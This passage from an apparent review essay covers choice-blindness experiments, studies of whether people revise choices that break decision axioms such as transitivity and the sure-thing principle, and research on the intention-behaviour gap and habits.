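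These are percentages of swaps, and percentages of people can give quite a different impression. In the moral survey, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants corrected 61% of their altered questionnaire answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one. So an experiment in which people caught most of the changes may still be reported as showing that most people are blind to their own choices.

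The pension study also suggests that someone who misses a swap may not be inventing reasons. Of the 115 explanations that followed an undetected swap, 62% still described the fund the person had originally chosen, and only 20% contained details that contradicted it. One participant said he had picked Futura Biotech because it was based on European government bonds. He named the new fund but described the one he had originally chosen. He had not checked the screen carefully, but he remembered what he had wanted and why. Another participant, who had chosen American and European bonds, praised the sustainable boom behind an Asian fund, which is much closer to P.S.'s explanation of the shovel.

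### When a false choice becomes a preference

Made-up reasons may affect people's later choices. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a version of the card trick in which participants later saw the same pairs of faces again. They chose their original face again in 93% of cases after an ordinary trial, but in only 56% after a swap. After a swap, they also tended to rate the face they had been handed above the one they had picked when they later judged the faces one at a time.

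Earlier research, much of it inspired by the theory of cognitive dissonance, had trouble proving that choices change preferences. People rate things more highly after choosing them, but the choice may have revealed a preference that the first rating measured badly. Swapping the chosen item for the rejected one avoids this problem because the person initially chose against the item they receive. Suppose a man picks a photograph of a dark-haired woman, is handed one of a blonde instead, explains that he has always liked blondes, and picks the blonde next time. His explanation was false when he gave it, but his preferences have since moved slightly towards it.

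It is less clear that giving reasons causes the change. Everyone in the experiment gave reasons and also believed they had made the choice, and either could be responsible. The same chapter describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen had actually shown nonsense words. When the researchers then told people which destination they had "chosen", they rated it more highly than before. In the chapter's account, nobody had to argue for the choice. Believing that one chose something may therefore be enough, though giving reasons might strengthen the effect. Johansson and colleagues suggested testing whether preferences shift more when people explain the swapped choice in words or when they rate it with a number. The effect may not be universal, since later researchers cite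 *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) as a contrary result.

The Swedish election study tested whether the effect extended to something people care about. After the discussion, the experimenter added up the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them on the wrong side. They then marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line. Their marks had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 in a control group whose answers were unaltered. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% were open to changing sides, but this includes people who were undecided at the start. Only 10% crossed to the other coalition and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided, though that is still a lot of movement for a conversation in the street. Because the researchers revealed the trick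 straight afterwards, they could not find out whether the shift would have lasted until polling day.

The effect did not appear in Argentina when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off, as reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants noticed only 40% of the altered answers, but nobody who had started with a candidate switched. In an online version that more than 3,000 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in Buenos Aires mostly said either that they could not bring themselves to vote for the other party or that the 12 questions had missed what mattered to them. In the United States, according to *Depolarizing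 American voters* (2020), false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

When the shift does occur, people make their next choice consistent with the one they believe they made last. This is a sort of consistency, and reflection may well promote it. But they never made that earlier choice, so the same tendency leads them away from what they had wanted a few minutes before.

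### Forgetting, politeness and silence

Participants may miss the swaps because they have forgotten their choices, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. McLaughlin and Somerville tested this explanation with five questions about the task and found that people with better scores did not catch significantly more swaps, though they admit that the test was crude. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for the moral survey results, because participants are unlikely to forget within minutes whether they approve of the state reading their email, even if they forget whether they circled a 7 or an 8.

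Politeness is harder to exclude. In the supermarket, half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This should have made them more careful, but with tea they noticed only 19.6% of the swaps, against 46.3% for the other shoppers. The gift may have made them reluctant to complain. Hall and colleagues preferred the explanation that shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice more swaps than they really had. They also pointed out that people seemed astonished when they learned of the trick, and that shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those whose product had not been swapped. The Argentine website offers a better check, because there was no experimenter to offend and the page asked people whether they wanted to change each answer. They still let 55% of the alterations stand. But the website always moved an answer to just across the midpoint,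 so many people may have found the new one acceptable.

In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many participants who seemed blind to a swap had noticed it and said nothing. They had 41 people in Germany choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, then on 8 of 30 trials showed them the one they had not chosen. Participants objected on 56% of those trials. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick, showed all the pairs again in a different order, and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked very few of the others. The ten who had never objected did as well on this test as everyone else. Most of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Participants who objected only some of the time had often thought they had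 pressed the wrong key.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the person said nothing. In a 2023 eye-tracking experiment, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had already found the same widening, along with slower responses, after swaps that people accepted. They took this as a sign of mental effort without awareness, whereas Grassi and colleagues think that at least some of the participants knew. The Argentine data have a similar pattern. People were less confident in altered answers even when they let them stand, and Rieznik and colleagues called this unconscious detection.

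The German results are strong for photographs but much weaker for faces, which a second group of 23 people judged. People later identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had let pass without comment, but only 29% of the face swaps. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two-thirds of all the unreported swaps, but 115 of the 135 noticed swaps involved photographs. With faces, people's pupils widened even on swaps they neither reported nor picked out later. Pupil width does not show whether someone consciously saw a mistake and then forgot which pair it was, or never became aware of it. The researchers also acknowledge that people may hesitate for different reasons when a conjuror, rather than a computer, presents the wrong picture. A screen can malfunction, but a card handed over in person seems to leave little room for error.

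If some people notice the wrong picture but say nothing, choice blindness is less common than estimated, but stated reasons are no more trustworthy. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew it was the wrong picture, so this was not confabulation. But their listeners heard an ordinary explanation, and the earlier comparisons of real and false reasons don't suggest that a listener could have told the difference.

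### Choices that people care about

The most obvious objection is that people may accept the wrong face or jam because they hardly had a preference to begin with. A good deal of evidence supports this. In both halves of the moral survey, people caught more reversals of the views they held more strongly. Politically active participants were better at catching reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. In the German experiments, people objected more often when they had felt sure of their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite studies where children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught nearly all of them.

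Weak preferences cannot explain every missed reversal. In the moral survey, people missed 31% of reversals even when they had marked the extreme end of the scale. People who described their moral or political convictions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that making the choice more personal did not help either. Perhaps someone can hold a strong opinion and still pay little attention to a form on which he has already recorded it.

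Choice blindness is good evidence that people monitor their own choices less closely than they think. In the original experiment, 84% of the participants who had caught nothing said they would certainly have noticed such a trick, or at least believed they would. The same method can be tried on anyone who makes a choice and then explains it, including language models and the people who grade AI systems' answers. The method cannot show that people lack stable goals where they care strongly. Hall and colleagues accept that nobody would leave the altar with the wrong spouse. Swapping an answer and asking about it a few minutes later also tests a person in only one situation, whereas long-range unity depends on what someone does across many situations over years.

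A voter might defend a position on petrol tax that he did not choose and still support the same party for the rest of his life. About half of the Swedes whose voting intention did not change said they were ignoring the false total because of their ideological identity or past votes. Given the many experiments on made-up reasons, we should be careful about accepting even that explanation, but their voting intention did stay the same.

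## Experiments that make people reflect on inconsistent choices

In the choice-blindness experiments, people had little chance to correct their answers because the experimenters hid the swap until the end. Other researchers show people their own conflicting choices side by side and ask what they want to do about them. This is the most direct test of whether reflection makes choices consistent, since people can see the conflict and remove it with a click. Lichtenstein tried something similar in 1968 with the student who bid more for one bet but chose the other.

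### Savage, Allais and the sure thing

Most of these experiments use lotteries, because expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, makes it clear which choices conflict. The theory follows from a few axioms, which are general rules about choice. One is transitivity, the rule that the professor broke in the money pump. Another, the sure-thing principle, is more contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, it requires a person comparing two options to ignore any circumstances in which both have the same result.

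In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave two problems to Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the principle. In a common version that uses dollars, a person draws one of 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
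| Second choice: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They then choose D, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. But in each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option they pick, and on the other eleven tickets A is identical to C and B to D. No set of utilities fits both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and choosing D over C means that it is less.

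Savage himself gave the forbidden pair of answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then persuaded himself he had made an error. Allais thought Savage had been right the first time. Someone who gives up a certain million and then draws ticket 1 will bitterly regret it, whereas someone who chooses D has no such sum to lose.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether ordinary people would side with Allais or Savage. They gave 29 people hypothetical problems of this kind, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate Savage's principle. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which people saw the arguments for both sides before they chose. They rated Allais's argument as more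 compelling, but most of them chose as Savage recommended in Allais's problem, so their ratings were a poor guide to their choices.

An experiment with 29 people making imaginary choices is weak evidence, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that a replication at the University of Osnabrück with 147 people and real payments had much the same result. Each participant again read an argument against their own choices. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to breaking it. The overall rate of violations stayed at about 41%.

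The kind of violation did change. At first, pairing B with C was about as common as Allais's pairing of A with D. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 remaining violations followed Allais's pattern. Nobody had offered an argument for pairing B with C, and most people who had chosen it gave it up. So reflection led people to favor choices they had a good argument for, whether or not those choices were consistent.

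### Choosing the rule before the lottery

An argument from an experimenter puts some pressure on people to agree. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had chosen themselves. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them six axioms as simple diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, participants could either let the experimenters apply it for them or make their own choices. This decision could affect their pay, and they had to wait 30 seconds before answering.

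The researchers mixed in the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should get C rather than A. On average, about 85% of students wanted their choices made for them according to each genuine axiom, compared with about 10% for each opposite. This suggests that they had mostly understood the rules and were not agreeing to everything.

The students then made 33 choices between real lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people had made errors on similar ones before. Adopting an axiom did not appear to help students follow it. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it on 30% of the occasions when they could have, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

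One of the examples the researchers give uses three lotteries:

- Black gives a 20% chance of $10.
- Grey gives a 40% chance of $6.
- White gives a 20% chance of $7.

A student chooses black when black, grey and white are all on offer, but chooses grey when white is missing. Nobody should want white, since black gives the same chance of a bigger prize, but having white on offer makes black look good. The student's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing an option someone didn't choose shouldn't change their choice.

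In the last part of the experiment, the student saw the rule and both choices on one screen, with an explanation of what the rule would have required. The student could change the lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Any answer, original or revised, might determine the payment. Across 468 such conflicts, students changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, left the conflict in place in 37%, and made some other change in 3%.

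Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they kept the rule almost four times as often as they dropped it. But the few students who had adopted the opposite rules dropped a rule in 35% of conflicts and changed their choices to fit it in only 20%.

However, in the follow-up experiment, the researchers tested 500 people online with the independence axiom alone, which requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse a preference between them. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its absurd opposite also in 31% of conflicts. So, for this rule at least, becoming consistent is poor evidence that someone has recognised a mistake.

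People who did badly on a test of tricky puzzles, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, were most inclined to side with the axiom. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices and 17% dropped the rule. Those above average split about evenly. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had "troubled me most" and reported letting the rule decide them all in the end. This is a sensible use of a rule, but the choices become consistent because the person hands the decision to the rule, not because they work out what they want.

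### Conflicts that people leave in place

Students left 37% of conflicts alone, and there are signs that many of these were not considered rejections of consistency. Students were probably getting tired, since they left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise a given axiom and 40% at their last. The figure rose more, from 33% to 65%, in another version of the experiment, where keeping the choice for oneself cost a dollar and students therefore adopted more rules and had more conflicts to deal with.

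Some of them probably did not understand the conflict either. In an earlier version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) reproduce a pair of lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Lottery B | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

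Lottery B is better than A, but someone who compares them column by column sees $16 against $3 in the middle and is drawn to A. Suppose each lottery has 100 tickets, numbered from the lowest prize to the highest. B pays $3 rather than $2 on tickets 6–10, $19 rather than $16 on tickets 11–15, and the same as A on every other ticket. The rule that one should choose B in such cases is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it was the most popular of the six axioms. Students still left 49% of their violations of it in place after reading an explanation, though it's hard to believe that they knowingly wanted less money.

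Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, tested how far the original conclusion applies to each axiom. They reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people, focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people treat violations of only two of them as mistakes. The table compares these findings with the original results.

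| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed lotteries | Dropped axiom | Left alone | Seen as mistakes by Bayle and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Ignore the removal of an option you did not choose | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | yes |
| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | yes |
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | no evidence |
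| Branch independence | Ignore a change to a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | no evidence |
| Independence | Ignore a third lottery mixed equally into both | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | no evidence |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with better odds throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | no evidence |

The overall figure of 47% depends on which conflicts the experimenters set up. Dominance and independence, where people made the fewest corrections, account for 290 of the 468 conflicts. The "no evidence" entries don't show that people reject those rules. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, for instance, students corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but there were only seven violations of the opposite rule to compare them with. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. If so,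 showing people a conflict helps only when it is simple enough to follow.

### Better choices today, and three weeks later

Benjamin and colleagues also wanted people to be able to understand the conflict between their choices, but without stating any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same investments in seven ways. For example, a student might see a half chance of a half chance of some income on one screen, and a quarter chance of the same income on another. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also asked about some pairs of choices that matched.

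The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46% of their conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed, so they did not simply change their answers whenever an experimenter queried them. By the end of that session, conflicts between differently presented choices had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. When students explained a revision, they most often said that they had made a mistake at first (46%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%).

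The fall in circular preferences slightly overstates the effect of reflection. The researchers asked students to rank the options, and a ranking can't contain a circle, so anyone who agreed to rank them automatically became transitive. Students could decline, though, and did so for about a quarter of the circles. The wording may also have given students a hint, because they read on a screen that they had chosen one way in one question "but" the other way in another, and the researchers later regretted using the word "but".

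One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had given up a safe investment at 35 to get there. These conflicts occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The students may have thought that what they had given up mattered. One theory is that it might matter by changing the outcome against which people measure gains and losses. Benjamin and colleagues tested this theory, but the students' choices did not shift in the direction it predicted.

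In the first session, the average number of circular patterns per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1, out of a possible three, as students revised their choices. At the start of the second session, two to four weeks later, the average was back up to 0.8, so about 70% of the improvement was gone. Other conflicts returned too, though not to their original level. The researchers think that students had learned to make more of an effort to avoid them.

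The students also did not settle firmly on the same investments. Their first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final answers 72.2%. This improvement suggests that the revisions were not arbitrary, but it is small compared with the fall in conflicts within each session. The agreement is also harder to interpret because most students were choosing between different sums the second time. Someone can reach a perfectly consistent set of choices in one session and a somewhat different set three weeks later, so the large gain in consistency does not imply a similar gain in the stability that long-range unity would need.

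### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck with a similar experiment. They tested 237 students in Bonn on four axioms and let them revise every choice. In about 25% of cases, a student broke an axiom in a way the researchers thought they could clearly interpret. They classed about 70% of these violations as intentional and 30% as mistakes.

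They had chosen lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. One set pays these amounts in euros, depending on which of three events occurs:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Lottery Y | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Lottery Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A person who hates regret might choose option Y over option X, to avoid getting 5 when she could have had 14. She might then choose Z over Y, to avoid getting 3 when she could have had 9, and X over Z, to avoid getting 9 when she could have had 24. Her preferences form a cycle, but she has the same intelligible reason for each choice. In 1991, Graham Loomes and his colleagues found this pattern in 21% of people. A clever dealer could exploit her, but she might still decide that avoiding regret is worth the risk.

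When the display showed which prizes went with which numbers, 52% of the students broke the dominance axiom at least once. When another 112 students saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and odds, nobody broke it. The display made little difference to how students treated their violations of the other three axioms. They mostly kept those violations either way, so visible regret cannot be the main reason the two experiments disagree.

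A larger part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the axiom. Excluding those people lowers the share of intentional violations by roughly 30 percentage points for every axiom, for example from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

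The definition of "intentional" also makes that verdict more likely. A student counted as violating an axiom intentionally if she broke it at first, was still breaking it at the end, and did not want it to choose for her. In about 71% of these cases, she had rejected the axiom at the start, so she only had to leave everything as it was. To count as having made a mistake, she had to press a button marked "Make Changes" and alter her lotteries. Some of the intentional violators surely meant what they did, but others may have been bored or may not have seen why the screen mattered.

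The two studies' results still differ when counted the same way. In their 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to the students who had seen the plain lists. In 95 conflicts, these students dropped the axiom 36% of the time, changed their lotteries 11% of the time and left the conflict alone 52% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck's American figures for the same four axioms were 14%, 44% and 38%.

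Several other differences could have contributed. In Ohio the axioms appeared among absurd rules, which may have made them look wise by comparison. In Bonn they appeared alone, under the modest name "choice assistants", and on average only 61% of students wanted each one. The Bonn students also reviewed all their choices for an axiom together. Someone who sees that she has broken a rule twice may reasonably conclude she doesn't believe in it, whereas someone who sees one lapse at a time is more likely to treat it as a slip.

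Benjamin and colleagues make a related criticism of the Ohio design. They argue that a simple general rule is obviously attractive, while the reasons for breaking it in a particular case are easy to overlook unless someone mentions them. Slovic and Tversky did mention them, and the violations persisted. On this reading, people reflect using whatever considerations are in front of them, so an experimenter can shift the result somewhat in either direction. That is troubling for anyone who hopes reflection will reveal what a person really wants. This reading fits the Osnabrück result, in which many people on each side changed their minds in response to the opposing argument.

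### Thinking it over alone

In ordinary life, people don't see their conflicting choices side by side, so they may not notice the conflict. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* offers an explanation. In its best-known example, students imagine they have just taken a hard exam and can buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Most would buy it if they had passed, and most would buy it if they had failed. But when they don't know the result, most would rather pay a fee to put off the decision. Those who passed would go to celebrate and those who failed would go to console themselves, but those who don't know their result have no clear reason to go. If they worked through both possibilities, they would see that they want the holiday either way, but people are often reluctant to do this.

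In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman that Benjamin and colleagues review, participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, without being told about any rule. An index of consistency, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. People might have improved more if they could have revised all their choices.

Extra time may also help. Paolo Crosetto and Alexia Gaudeul let people change their minds continuously for 20 seconds, and found that an inferior third option (like the white lottery) swayed their first choices but not their final ones. However, in *The Impact of Statistical Learning on Violations of the Sure-Thing Principle*, Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) let people learn the odds through experience, and violations did not decline.

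Writing down reasons seems to reduce some kinds of inconsistency. People choosing between two medical programmes often prefer the safe one when the experimenter describes the results in lives saved, and the risky one when the experimenter describes the same results in lives lost. In one experiment reviewed by Benjamin and colleagues, asking people to write out their reasons before choosing removed this difference. In three others, it only reduced the difference.

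In an experiment with jam, however, listing reasons made people's judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked far apart. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had listed reasons and 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler thought that people asked for reasons pick features that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then adjust their opinion to match.

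Students may not care whether their preferences match those of experts, so Wilson and other colleagues (1993) measured how happy students were with a poster they chose to take home. They could choose art prints by painters such as Monet or humorous pictures with captions. Students who had analysed their reasons chose the humorous pictures more often than the others did, and three weeks later they were less happy with their choice than the others were. The researchers suggested that a joke is easy to praise in words but that the original liking for the painting comes back, which would mean that reasoning changed the students' choices without changing their underlying tastes.

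Later experiments examined consistency more directly. Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis (2009) found that deliberating made people's judgements of the same things less consistent. In the same year, Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people who relied more on their feelings when choosing between products made fewer circular choices. But Janet McMackin and Slovic (2000) showed that the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. It made people's judgements of advertisements worse, as it had with jam, but improved their estimates of facts such as the length of a river. Benjamin and colleagues similarly write that justifying one's reasoning tends to help in classroom mathematics but can do harm when choices depend on feelings.

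Most replications have tested related claims rather than the jam and poster experiments themselves. Schooler's finding that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise held up when a large group of laboratories repeated it in 2014, although the size of the effect depended heavily on when people wrote the description. Dijksterhuis's claim that people make better complex choices when distracted than when deliberating did not hold up when Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested it on 399 people and pooled the earlier studies. It is therefore reasonable to believe that putting a preference into words can distort it, but not to rely on a drop as large as the one from 0.55 to 0.11.

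A lottery is unusually well suited to verbal reasoning, because a few numbers on a screen can describe everything that matters about it. The Monet, by contrast, has qualities that its owner may never manage to name. In Benjamin's experiment, someone else had also already found the two conflicting choices. A person thinking alone has to notice the conflict first, and she may think only of reasons that concern her current choice.

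## Intentions, habits and moral argument in everyday conduct

A person can notice that her conduct conflicts with her goals, decide sensibly what to do about it, and then not do it. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap, and researchers have since measured a similar gap between stated values and actions in language models. In the psychological research, an intention is an instruction people give themselves, such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week". *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes intentions as the point where deliberation ends. If reasoning in words governs everyday conduct, it should do so largely through intentions.

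### From intention to action

Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, pooled ten studies that compared people's intentions to meet public guidelines for exercise with what they went on to do. The 3,899 participants divided like this (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding):

| | Exercised enough | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
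| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

People rarely exercised enough without intending to, but 46% of those who intended to exercise enough did not. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, likewise attribute most of the gap between intentions and behavior to people who intend to change but don't, rather than to people who change without intending to.

Comparisons like this can make intentions look more powerful than they are, because someone who already runs every morning will also say that she intends to run. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined earlier reviews covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour, so intentions account for about 18% of the variation in people's behaviour. In the studies that allowed for past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22, or about 5% of the variation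 that past behaviour left unexplained. Self-reports also inflate the figures. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a review in which people's intentions and sense of control together explained 26% of the variation in the exercise they reported, but only 12% when researchers measured exercise objectively.

To test whether intentions cause behaviour, an experimenter has to change some people's intentions and leave other people's alone. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that did this with random assignment. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) and changed behaviour by 0.36, relative to the control groups.

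If intentions and behaviour both follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that 75 of every 100 treated people ended up with a stronger intention than the average untreated person, but only 64 of every 100 did more than that person. Both figures would have been 50 if the treatments had done nothing. Conner and Norman still consider this the most comprehensive review of its kind, and they present two narrower ones alongside it. The percentages in the table also assume bell curves.

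| Experiments | Number | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) | Treated people above the untreated average: intention | Treated people above the untreated average: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 75% | 64% |
| Exercise or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 74% | 66% |
| Exercise only | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 67% | 56% |
| Treatments that failed to change intentions | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 53% | 58% |

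The 15 treatments in the last row, also from Webb and Sheeran, barely changed what people intended, yet they changed behaviour more than half as much as the successful treatments did. So part of the 0.36 effect on behaviour probably came from something other than changed intentions, such as greater confidence. Intentions did seem to matter, because the treatments that changed them most also tended to change behaviour most (the correlation across experiments was 0.57).

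The evidence is mixed on whether thinking harder about an intention makes a person more likely to keep it. Intentions that stay the same over time predict behaviour much better than those that waver, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.27 respectively in seven studies that Conner and Norman describe. People also act more reliably on intentions that follow closely from their other beliefs about the behaviour, which gives some support to the idea that reflection helps. But in a study of precautions against Covid-19, how carefully people had thought about an attitude did not predict whether they acted on it, while how important it was to them did. Whether people find an activity pleasant also predicts changes in their behaviour better than whether they think it healthy. This is a problem for attempts to persuade people to exercise, because it is easier to argue about whether exercise is healthy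 than whether it is pleasant.

People fail to act on their intentions for many ordinary reasons. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb review, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they had intended to do after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Few people check their bank balance regularly or keep track of what they eat, partly because they would rather not know. Verbal reflection can also widen the gap between intention and action. When people want one thing but think they should do another, they may talk themselves out of the intention by finding a justification for indulging, as Schelling's smoker did on the way to the shop.

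### How habits start behaviour

People also do a great deal without forming an intention at the time. A *habit* is a learned link between a situation and a response, so that the situation alone can trigger the response. Suppose someone makes coffee when she enters the kitchen each morning and gets the same reward each time. Each repetition strengthens the link a little, until walking into the kitchen is enough to make her reach for the coffee jar.

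A 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues followed habit formation in 96 volunteers, who each chose something to do every day at a fixed point in their routine, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch. They regularly rated how automatic the act felt, and the ratings typically rose fast at first and then levelled off. The people whose ratings fitted this curve well took a median of 66 days to get close to the plateau, with a range from 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are extrapolations. The volunteers began with a deliberate, and in that sense verbal, choice, but the act became automatic through repetition.

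Estimates of how much behaviour is habitual depend on the definition of habit. In 2002 Wendy Wood and colleagues had students record every hour what they were doing and thinking. The students did about 43% of the recorded actions almost every day and usually in the same setting, often while thinking about something else. Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025) sent prompts to the phones of 105 people at random moments for a week. Participants reported that habit had started 65% of what they were doing. But 46% of all their actions were both habitual and intended, so only about a fifth started from habit without a matching intention. This suggests that people's habits usually match their intentions.

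A habit can continue even when it no longer matches what a person wants. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people at a cinema either fresh popcorn or popcorn that was a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less if it was stale. Those with a strong habit ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. But people with this habit ate less of the stale popcorn when they were in a meeting room, or when they were in the cinema and had to use their non-dominant hand. Both changes disrupted the usual link between the situation and the movement, which gave people's preferences more influence on how much they ate, although neither change gave them a new reason to dislike stale popcorn.

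Ji and Wood (2007) asked people what they intended to do in the coming week about buying fast food, watching television news and taking the bus. Intentions predicted the behaviour of people with weak habits, while people with strong habits tended to carry on as before, regardless of their stated intentions. In an earlier study, Wood and other colleagues followed students who were moving to a new university. Old habits, such as exercising or reading a newspaper, tended to survive if the new setting resembled the old one. Where the setting had changed, intentions had more influence on what the students did.

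Sheeran and Webb report that as people gain experience with a behaviour, the link between intention and action first strengthens and then weakens. A person who has been to the gym a few times knows what it involves, so her intention to go is steadier and she is more likely to act on it. After many more visits, going becomes automatic, and her intention is a weaker predictor of whether she goes.

Psychologists disagree about how to measure habit, and how strongly these findings support the idea that habit overrides intention depends partly on the measure used. The simplest measure is how often someone has done the thing before. But a person might take the bus 200 times a year because she decides to each time, so researchers cannot identify a habit from frequency alone. Ji and Wood therefore also measured how stable the setting was. Even frequent repetition in a stable setting doesn't show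 that the setting triggers the act, because someone can deliberately do the same thing in the same place.

Another common method is a questionnaire in which people rate statements about a behaviour, such as whether they do it automatically, whether they do it often, and whether it is typical of them. Critics objected that frequency and self-image are not the same as habit, and a shorter version kept only the four statements about automaticity. A deeper objection is that the questionnaire asks people to report the cause of their own behaviour, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did badly. Defenders reply that people do not need to observe the trigger, because they can notice afterwards that they locked the door or ate half a packet of biscuits without thinking about it. This seems reasonable for some habits, but the questionnaire would miss any that people do not notice at all.

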